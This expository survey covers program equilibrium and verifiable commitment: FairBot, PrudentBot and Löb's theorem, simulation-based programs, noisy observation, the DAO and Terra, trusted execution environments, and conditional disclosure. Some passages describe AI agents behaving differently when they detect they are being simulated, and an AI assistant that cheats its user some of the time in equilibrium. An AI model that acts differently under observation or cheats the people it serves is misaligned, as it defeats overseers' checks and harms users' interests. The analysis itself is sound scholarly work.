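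*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) notes that disclosure can even create equilibria worse than those of the original game. If each driver in Chicken dares with probability p, each expects a payoff of 3 - 12p². In the random equilibrium without disclosure, each expects 8/3. With disclosure, both drivers could submit a program that dares with probability 40% against a copy of itself and with certainty against any other program. They would crash 16% of the time and expect only 1.08 each. Neither could do better by switching programs alone, because the other driver would then be certain to dare.

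Talking beforehand is more useful here than in the original cap exchange. If Rose announces that she will submit a particular exact-copy program and Bill believes her, his best reply is to submit the same text. She then does best to keep her word, and she would gain nothing by deceiving him and defecting. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about a buyer and a seller in an office full of draft contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same one, and they are much more likely to do so if they can talk first. But talk may not settle a disagreement over terms. If Bill submits the program that gives him 7/3 and Rose submits one that gives them 2 each, the texts differ and both programs defect. (How agents might choose among equilibria is a separate problem.)

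### Trivial differences

The National Popular Vote compact has the same structure as an exact-copy program, since it takes effect only when states with a majority of the electoral votes have enacted it in "substantially the same form". However, a court could overlook a difference in punctuation between two states' laws, while an exact-copy program would not count them as a match.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against programs that behave the same way but are written differently. Critch points out that changing a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does, is enough to make it defect. Two such programs also defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Howard noticed that even extra spaces could divide a population into groups that cooperate internally but not with each other.

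In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mismatch leaves each player with a payoff of 1, the same as without the programs. In Chicken, a mismatch can be much worse. If two drivers both want to swerve but their programs differ by one space, each program treats the other as a deviator and dares, so both drivers get -9.

An obvious remedy is to compare what programs do instead of their text. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program Equilibrium: A Program Reasoning Approach*, consider this unrealistic for ordinary programming languages, and no general procedure can determine whether any two programs behave alike. They therefore use simple decision trees whose branches can depend on what the other players do. This allows players with different texts to cooperate, but checking whether a set of strategies has a consistent outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. Nakayama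 instead extends Howard's program to recognise a family of similar programs as well as exact copies.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* replaces the exact comparison with a score for how much the two sides' policies differ. Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a threshold and cooperate if their score is no higher than it. Each player's score is the gap between the two thresholds plus independent random noise, uniform between 0 and 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If Bill lowers his to 1 - d, with d no more than 1/2, he defects with probability 2d and Rose defects with probability d. In the cap exchange, a player who defects gains 1 and the other loses 2. Bill therefore gains 2d from his own defections and loses 2d from Rose's, so he has no reason to lower his threshold. A small mismatch causes only occasional defection, but both players need a source they trust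 to provide the scores.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other program instead of comparing source code. Other researchers have designed programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate. Oesterheld notes that the exact-copy program defects against all these programs, even when they would cooperate with one another.

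## Programs that prove or simulate what the other will do

To cooperate safely with a program that is not an exact copy of itself, Bill's or Rose's program has to predict what the other will do. It can look for a mathematical proof about the other program's code, or run the code and see what it outputs. Both methods seem circular when the other program does the same, because each prediction then depends on the other.

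### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program named FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because numbers can encode programs and proofs, Peano arithmetic can also prove statements about what a program will do and which proofs exist.

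No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates, so if Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate. The opponent therefore can't get the 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and the most it can get is the 2 from mutual cooperation.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that the program will cooperate. It finds no such proof for a program that always defects, so it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb had published in 1955. Most people expect the two programs to defect,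 and when Critch put a version of the problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of them at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem concerns any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. If the system can prove the statement

□P → P

(if there is a proof of P, then P is true), then it can prove P itself.

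There are statements P for which a consistent system cannot prove □P → P, even though this formula means only that a proof of P would be reliable. One example is "0 = 1". For this P, the formula amounts to the claim that the system has no proof of 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this could also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

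Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare the theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy. They cite the logician Raymond Smullyan's story of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan argued from Löb's theorem that the cure is bound to work.

The proof is short. Suppose the system can prove □P → P.

1. Construct a sentence S that means "if there is a proof of S, then P is true". It can refer to itself in the same way as the contracts that Peters and Szentes studied.
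2. Suppose there is a proof of S. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "there is a proof of S". Together with S, this gives a proof of P.
3. By assumption, if there is a proof of P, then P is true. So if there is a proof of S, then P is true.
4. Step 3 is what S says, so the argument up to this point proves S.
5. Since there is now a proof of S, P follows.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

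Suppose two people separately write FairBots. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. Similarly, □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, both programs would then cooperate.
3. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true. This follows from the definitions of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
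4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The argument depends only on what the two programs do, so it still works if one of them has extra spaces or is written in another programming language. Barasz and colleagues add that the two FairBots may use different formal systems. It is enough that both systems prove everything that some shared system proves, and that the argument works in the shared system.

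### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 from a program that always cooperates, when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent both cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

PrudentBot runs the second test in a slightly stronger formal system, Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot, for example, defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Without the added axiom, PrudentBot would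 not cooperate even with itself.

The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four, but no program does best against every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot scores 1 against TrollBot, while a program that always cooperates scores 2. The researchers think opponents like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally.

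Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer the objection that it is unfair to defect against a program that always cooperates. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the person should infect their friends to return the favour. Critch and colleagues add that PrudentBots might drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would make it harder for unconditional defectors to survive.

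Oesterheld is less sure that cooperating with programs that always cooperate is a mistake. In an interview with Filan (2026) on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, he imagines an opponent who picks a program at random from a list. The first program always cooperates, and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that defects against the first therefore loses the cooperation of the second. If the opponent rarely picks the first, defecting against it loses more than it gains.

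### Programs with a limited search

FairBot as defined so far is an idealisation, because no algorithm can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. Critch studied a version that a computer could in principle run, which checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent will cooperate.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to this version, because each step of the argument makes the proof longer and the program can't use a proof that exceeds its limit, k. Critch solved this by proving a statement about all large values of k at once. That general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds roughly the number of characters needed to write k. In binary this is about log₂ k, so a limit of one billion takes only 30 digits to write. The proof that the programs need therefore grows far more slowly than k, and it fits within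 the limit when k is large enough.

Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f(k) grows sufficiently faster than log k, the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two limited FairBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate, and f(k) is k.

Critch extended the result to pairs of programs with different code and different limits on proof length. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and must search through longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate if both limits are high enough.

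### Defect unless, cooperate unless

Critch and colleagues compared the limited FairBot, which defects unless it proves that its opponent will cooperate, with a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. The second program looks friendlier because it never exploits opponents, defecting only when it has proof that they will defect too. If its proofs are limited to 10 characters, it cooperates even with an unconditional defector, because no proof that short exists, but if the limit is a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

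When the limits are high, two defect-unless programs cooperate with each other and two cooperate-unless programs defect, which is the opposite of what most people expect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the defect-unless pair would do. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% expected the search to fail and the programs to defect.

Both results follow from the bounded form of Löb's theorem. A cooperate-unless program defects if it finds a short proof that the pair will defect, which makes the prediction true, and the theorem guarantees that a short enough proof exists. Oesterheld points out in the same interview that the logic does not depend on which action is better for the players. Two programs that each choose action A if they can prove that the other will choose A, and B otherwise, will both choose A. The designer therefore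 has to make the program try to prove the good outcome.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when a defect-unless program plays a cooperate-unless program, the first defects and the second cooperates, but could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the outcome with a transposition argument and checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

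One would expect the conjecture to hold because swapping the names of the two actions turns each program into the other. If the proof system treats both names alike, the swap also turns any proof that the cooperate-unless program cooperates into an equally long proof that the defect-unless program defects. If the defect-unless program found a proof that its opponent cooperates, it would cooperate too, and the swapped proof that it defects would have a false conclusion. That is impossible in a sound system, so the defect-unless program finds no proof and defects. By the same reasoning, the cooperate-unless program finds no proof of defection, so it cooperates and gets 0.

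Critch and colleagues think human institutions may behave similarly. Two organisations could each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, and let the other inspect their rules, staff and culture. They could then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would work because each organisation's policy is to cooperate on learning that the prediction is true. It would not be a legally enforceable contract. However, organisations that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other may start defecting when they become more transparent.

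### Simulation with a small chance of stopping

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. This works if only Rose's program does it, because Bill then does best to submit a program that cooperates. But if both programs do it, they run each other forever and neither produces an action.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, a program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so eventually a simulated program cooperates outright. The program simulating it copies that move, as does every program further up the chain, and both players cooperate.

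To see whether an opponent could do better by defecting, let x be the probability that it cooperates. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 - ε)x. In the cap exchange, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if they cooperate themselves. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

1 + 2[ε + (1 - ε)x] - x = 1 + 2ε + x(1 - 2ε)

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff rises with x, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If ε is 1/2, the opponent gets 2 whatever it does. This limit on ε depends on the payoffs, and would be 2/3 if mutual cooperation gave 3 and defecting on a cooperator gave 4.

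Unlike FairBot, this program loses a little to an unconditional defector, because with probability ε it cooperates without simulating its opponent. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. When two such programs play each other, computing one program's action takes an average of 1/ε runs, including the first.

| ε | Average runs when two simulating programs meet | Simulating program's payoff against a constant defector | Constant defector's payoff |
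|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking back one round. In two-player games, Oesterheld's method can turn any repeated-game strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move into a single-round program that is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

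### More than two players

With three players, a program that simulates both of its opponents may never finish. Each run starts 2(1 - ε) further runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, so the simulations can multiply faster than they end. The chance that they ever finish is then ε/(1 - ε), which is about 11% when ε is 10%.

Cooper and colleagues note that a program can sometimes simulate just one randomly chosen opponent. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which any defection leads everyone to defect, but it fails when a program has to punish a particular player. If player 2 defects in a simulation, the program can't determine whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

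Their solution uses a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 that all the programs can read. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on shorter versions of the list that leave out some of the first numbers. The simulated programs therefore reach smaller counts, so the simulations must eventually end. The results look like the history of a repeated game, and a program can use them to identify who deviated first.

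With a shared list, these programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than their threat point, including those that require the players to coordinate their random choices. This is close to the folk theorem for programs that compare source code. For small ε, the programs are certain to halt, but they repeat the same simulations so many times that their expected running time is infinite unless they store and reuse the results.

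If each program has only its own private random numbers, the result is weaker, but it still holds in games where a player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's action, as in the cap exchange. Cooper and colleagues show how it can fail in other games, using an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, so the two honest pirates have to hire lawyers at the same time.

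Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one opponent's simulations. Each opponent then has a 3/4 chance of seeing a defector and otherwise sees a cooperator. Because their random numbers are independent, the opponents often see different things, and then only one hires a lawyer. The first pirate gets 10.75 on average if the opponents respond to defection with lawyers, and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both are more than the 10 from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates, so such programs cannot achieve the full folk theorem.

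Extra simulations can help in some games. Suppose Rose has $3, which she can keep or send to Bill. Sending it doubles it to $6, and Bill can then return $4 or keep everything. If Rose's program simulates Bill's once and sends the money if Bill's program returns its share, a program that returns the money with probability z earns Bill

z(6 - 4z)

Bill earns the most, $2.25 on average, when his program returns the money with probability z = 3/4, so he gains by cheating a quarter of the time. If Rose's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if Bill's program returns it in both, he earns z²(6 - 4z) on average. This is highest when z is 1, so he does best by always returning the money, which earns him $2 and Rose $4.

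### Do the different programs cooperate with each other?

Programs that can cooperate with more than exact copies of themselves would still be of limited use if each design cooperated only with its own kind. Oesterheld examined four designs in his note on compatibility: FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulating program, and a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". This last program can easily prove that statement when it faces a copy of itself, because both halves then mean the same thing. With one adjustment to PrudentBot, every pair among the four cooperates and is in equilibrium.

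FairBot's game against the simulating program shows why. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so the simulating program cooperates too. The prediction is again self-fulfilling, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

PrudentBot needs the adjustment because the simulating program cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε and so fails the original second test. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with the simulating program if θ is no more than 1 - ε. If θ is 95% and ε is 10%, PrudentBot always defects, and the simulating program gets an expected payoff of only 0.9.

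### Cost, readability and robustness

The simplest way to search for a proof is to try every string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try likely proofs first. If the first string it checks is the known proof that two FairBots cooperate, it can finish in a fraction of a second. But a ready-made proof helps less the more the two implementations differ. In 2022 they still considered it an open problem to get two such programs to cooperate on an ordinary computer with a practical search method, although they expected it to be possible. They also left open whether a version of PrudentBot with a limited search exists.

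Simulation is easier to program, but a small ε can make it repetitive. Filan observes that FairBot only has to find its proof once, while two simulating programs may simulate each other a hundred times before they reach the same result. Oesterheld suggests that a program could detect this pattern and skip the intermediate runs.

The methods also differ in what they require of the opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues argue that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas a simulating program only has to run it. Critch and colleagues see some benefit in requiring a proof, because FairBot defects against code that is too complicated to analyse, which gives designers a reason to write programs that others can understand. Filan and Oesterheld both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about another agent, but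 it is uncertain whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs. Critch and colleagues have a partial answer, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with at least a given probability. If this probability is close to 1, two of these programs nearly always cooperate.

Simulation has its own weakness outside the model, because a program that could detect that it was being simulated might cooperate then and defect when its action counted. In the program game, a program cannot detect this because it receives the same kind of input in a simulation as in actual play.

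Early experience favoured simulation. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), attempts to analyse opponents' code worked so badly in a 2013 tournament of Prisoner's Dilemma programs that the top finishers ignored the code. The organisers of a later tournament gave the programs a built-in way to simulate their opponents.

Barasz and colleagues did not claim that intelligent agents would cooperate in practice. They noted that even limited searches might need very long computations, and they stressed that their results assume each program receives a perfectly reliable copy of the other's source code.

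## Can a commitment be checked?

Every commitment described so far depends on a check. A court has to find out whether Bill delivered his cap, a driver has to see the other driver's steering wheel fly out of the window, and a program has to receive the code that will actually run. Most of the models assume that these checks are perfect, but even a very small imperfection can change what the models predict.

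### Seeing the commitment imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a first mover loses the advantage of committing if the second mover's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a small game whose payoffs resemble those in a market with two firms. In effect, the leader chooses whether to expand, and the follower chooses whether to yield or resist. The leader's payoff, in German marks, comes first.

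| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the two choose at the same time, the leader does better by holding back, whatever the follower does, so the follower resists and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's choice before choosing, the leader expands, the follower yields, and the leader gets 4.80.

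Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. A follower who is certain that the leader expanded will treat a report that it held back as an error and yield anyway. The leader then does better by holding back, which gets it 6.40, so no equilibrium has the leader expanding for certain. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is the one without commitment, in which the leader holds back and the follower ignores the report.

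Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. If reports are wrong with probability ε, this game also has an equilibrium in which the leader expands with probability 1 - ε. The follower yields after a report of expansion. After the opposite report, it is equally likely that the leader held back and that the report is wrong, and the follower yields with probability

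(1 - 4ε)/(2 - 4ε)

The leader then gets 4.78 on average when 1% of reports are wrong and 4.60 when 10% are, so the noise reduces the leader's payoff only slightly. But a third equilibrium lies close to the outcome without commitment, and the payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

In Huck and Müller's experiment, 13 of 20 leaders expanded in the first round when 1% of reports were wrong, and 19 did so by the fifth. When 10% were wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14. Followers mostly believed the report, and leaders learned that committing earned them more. This is good evidence that a little noise does not stop people from committing, but weaker evidence about agents who reason as strictly as Bagwell's followers.

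Bagwell's argument applies less to Chicken, because one driver daring while the other swerves is an equilibrium even without commitment. Noise in what the second driver sees still prevents the first driver from choosing that equilibrium. The second driver may plan to dare no matter what she sees thrown from the other car, and a first driver who expects this will keep the steering wheel and swerve.

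A small cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as noise does. If the leader is sure to commit, the follower has no reason to pay to look, and if the follower doesn't look, the leader has no reason to commit. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games such a cost leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't see the leader's action. The value of commitment returns if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that it can also survive in full, in an equilibrium with random choices, when the second mover in a contest can buy a more precise signal.

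### Secret contracts

Some commitments are hidden altogether. The sales bonus raised one firm's profit from 400 to 450 only because the rival knew about it and cut its sales to 15 units. If the rival cannot see the contract and keeps selling 20 units, the same bonus makes the manager sell 27.5 units, and profit falls to about 344. Announcing the bonus would not help, because the rival has no reason to believe the announcement. If the rival believed it and sold 15 units, the owner could secretly cancel the bonus and earn about 506.

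Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether unobservable contracts can serve as commitments. They cannot if everybody knows that the owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the usual problems between them. Otherwise, a secret contract may have some effect. For example, a rival who knows that owners must pay managers for results can infer something about the manager's incentives without reading the contract.

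### The lock and the promise

Suppose Bill locks his blue cap in a glass box that will open as soon as Rose puts her red cap into a second compartment. Rose can test the lock, and if it works she no longer has to trust Bill's character. She still has to trust the mechanism, which must have no second key and must open when it should. She also has to trust the context, meaning everything besides the mechanism that must be right for Bill's promise to be kept. The cap in the box must be the one Bill offered, not a cheap copy, and he must not have sold it to somebody else. She can't check either of these conditions by testing the lock.

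Mathematicians who use proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, face both problems. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in these programs and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept an invalid proof. Its developers fixed the bugs. Another proof assistant, Lean, reduces the danger by letting several independently written programs check the same proof. But none of these programs can check whether the formal statement matches its author's description in English, so somebody who understands the subject has to read it.

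### The DAO and Terra

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It moves money automatically when certain conditions hold. Anyone can read the code, and the network runs that same code, so smart contracts come closer than most arrangements to the ideal of the program game. Two famous failures show what can still go wrong.

The DAO, a crowdfunded investment fund, started on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Its code paid out a withdrawal before updating the investor's balance. A program with 10 coins in the fund could withdraw them and, on receiving them, withdraw another 10 because its recorded balance had not changed. Within months, attackers used this flaw to take about $50 million.

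Ethereum's computers had run the contract exactly as written, but it did not do what its investors thought it did. Trying to prove that nobody could withdraw more than their balance would have exposed the flaw, if somebody had thought to try. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted an altered ledger that returned the money. This helped the investors, but it also showed that a large enough group could cancel a supposedly irreversible commitment. Hobbes's question of who binds the enforcer applies here too, with the network's users as the sovereign.

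Terra, which collapsed in 2022, had no comparable bug. It issued a coin called UST that was supposed to stay worth one dollar. Holders could always exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of a second coin, LUNA, which the system created as needed. If UST fell to 98 cents, traders could buy it, exchange it and make 2 cents, and their buying would push the price back up. This worked only while people wanted LUNA. When LUNA was worth $50, redeeming one UST created a fiftieth of a coin, but at one cent it created 100 coins. When people lost confidence and rushed to redeem UST, the new LUNA drove down LUNA's price, so each further redemption created even more of it. About $45 billion of market value disappeared in less than a week.

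The code delivered what it specified, a dollar's worth of LUNA at the current price. But holders had relied on being able to get a dollar, and no proof about the code could have guaranteed that, because it depended on what other people would pay for LUNA.

### Is this the code that is running?

Outside a blockchain, Rose has a more basic worry, because Bill can show her an honest program and run a different one. Even a flawless proof about the code her program received would not show how the code Bill runs will behave. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, list this problem among the main obstacles to using program equilibria in practice.

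The leading technical remedy is trusted hardware. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change them. The chip also produces a signed statement containing a short fingerprint that identifies the program inside, a procedure called remote attestation. Rose can read Bill's source code, compute its fingerprint, and check that it matches the one in the statement. According to *Conditional Recall*, these protections slow AI computations on one recent family of Nvidia chips by at most 7%, so the slowdown need not prevent their use with language models.

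Rose must now trust the chip's manufacturer instead of Bill. She must also trust that nobody has broken the chip's isolation, which researchers have done by measuring how long operations take or observing which parts of memory a program uses. The statement covers only what happens inside the chip. If the program's output is an instruction to hand over the cap, Bill can ignore it as long as he still holds the cap. The protected program needs control of whatever Bill has promised to deliver, which is easier to arrange for digital money than for caps.

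### Committing to forget

*Conditional Recall* proposes using the same hardware to let AI agents commit to forgetting, which people can hardly do. A buyer of information wants to inspect it before paying, but after inspecting it no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem. A protected AI agent might solve it by reading the information, deciding whether to buy it, and deleting it if it declines. The paper also suggests that rival countries could inspect each other's weapons in a similar way before negotiating, without either being able to use what it learned in an attack.

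Forgetting can also replace a commitment about prices. In one of their examples, a shop meets the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day and values it at some amount between 0 and 1, all equally likely. If the shop remembers a purchase, it will raise the price the next day, so the customer is reluctant to buy on the first. The shop then charges 0.3 on the first day and, on the second, 0.6 to a customer who bought and 0.3 to one who did not. It earns 0.45 on average. A shop that is certain to forget the customer charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average.

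The customer's average benefit after payment falls from 0.325 to 0.25, a loss larger than the shop's gain. So a verifiable commitment to forget does not necessarily help both sides, and neither does a verifiable commitment to dare in Chicken. The commitment to forget also depends on the hardware working, because an agent that could keep a hidden copy would only be promising to forget.

### Reading a neural network

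Even if the fingerprint matches and Rose has the right program, she may not be able to learn what she needs to know from it. How much she can learn depends on the kind of program.

Engineers can prove that some ordinary software does what it should. They have done so for seL4, the core of an operating system used in unmanned military helicopters, and for CompCert, which translates programs written in the language C into instructions a processor can run. In both cases they could state exactly what the software was supposed to do. A program that holds a deposit and releases it when a payment arrives is a good candidate for such a proof.

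A neural network's commitments are hard to check, even when its code is disclosed. The code is mainly simple arithmetic applied to billions of numbers set during training. Another agent can read every number and still not know what the network will do when keeping a promise goes against its interests. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that independently trained networks may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

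Researchers are developing tools for interpreting a network's internal activity, but they cannot yet use them to prove that an agent built on a large network will keep a promise. For now, an AI agent's commitment is easiest to check if it does not depend on the network. The agent can put money under the control of a small program that the other side can verify, just as a person whom others don't trust can leave a deposit.

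### Disclosing on condition

Complete openness may also put an agent at risk. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory. The first offers a split, and if the second refuses, they fight. The first does not know whether the second is strong or weak. The second could let in inspectors to show which it is, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and the first country could then attack there. Without knowing the weak point, the first country would find an attack too risky, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one.

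A numerical example shows why the countries may fight. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the second country wins with probability 70% if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. War is worth 0.6 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one. The first country can offer 0.6, which either kind will accept, and keep 0.4. Or it can offer 0.2, which gives it 0.8 if its opponent is weak and a war worth 0.2 if its opponent is strong. The low offer is better on average if the chance of facing a strong opponent is below two-thirds. In that case a strong country fights, although both countries would prefer a settlement. Proving its strength would expose its weak point and bring it an offer of only 0.6, which is no more than it expects from war.

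DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure itself conditional. The second country's commitment device reveals its information only if the first country's device is bound to use that information in an agreed way, for instance by offering a strong opponent 0.65 and leaving the weak point alone. A strong second country then gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and the first country gets 0.35 instead of 0.2. They prove a folk theorem for such devices. Any feasible outcome can occur in equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure against opponents who punish it and disclose nothing to it. Earlier results by the economist Françoise Forges, which did not allow verified disclosure, covered only outcomes that gave nobody a reason to lie about private information.

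To verify the device, however, the other side has to read the code, which may contain the secret. An agent could keep the rules that govern its choices separate from its private data and show only the rules. Another option is to put copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they inspect each other fully and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal to work towards and say that today's institutions and AI systems lack the abilities it requires.

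### Judging by similarity

An agent could disclose still less, just a fingerprint of its network. If two fingerprints match, the networks are the same, and anyone can check this without understanding either network. The agents in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* see even less, only a noisy score for how much their policies differ. In principle the score is enough, because for any outcome that gives both players more than their threat points, some way of scoring differences makes that outcome an equilibrium.

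A natural score can also remove some unfair equilibria. Full disclosure allows an equilibrium in which Bill gets 7/3 and Rose 4/3. Suppose instead that the score treats the two players alike, is lowest between copies, and reveals little about very different policies. Then the best equilibrium in games like the cap exchange gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

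How often Bill and Rose can cooperate depends on the kind of noise. With uniform noise, they can always cooperate. With any single-peaked noise, such as a bell curve, they are in equilibrium only if they choose the same threshold and it is no higher than the peak. On a bell curve, half of all scores between identical policies lie above the peak, so Bill and Rose can cooperate at most half the time, which gives them 1.5 each instead of 2.

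The researchers also trained neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Networks that started from random settings and repeatedly adapted to each other generally ended up defecting. The researchers first trained other networks to do well against both copies of themselves and random opponents. When these networks then adapted to each other, they reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of 28 runs. Their average payoff was -2.77, compared with -5 for mutual defection and -1 for full cooperation. So networks can learn to cooperate based on a similarity score, but they lost much of their initial cooperation as they adapted to each other.

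### When checking helps and when it harms

The remaining option is to run the other agent and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can do this at a cost. In the main example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the assistant is honest, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it cheats, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without a way to check, she keeps her money in the bank. With simulation, she can pay $7,000 to learn what the assistant will do before she decides.

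In the new equilibrium, Bobble still cheats 7% of the time. If it never cheated, Alice would have no reason to pay for the simulation, and without the simulation it would always cheat. Alice simulates Bobble five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Blind trust earns her 93% of $25,000 minus 7% of $100,000, or $16,250 on average, and simulation earns her the same after its cost. Bobble expects $25,000 whether it cheats or not. Both do better than if Alice had kept her money in the bank, although that outcome is still an equilibrium.

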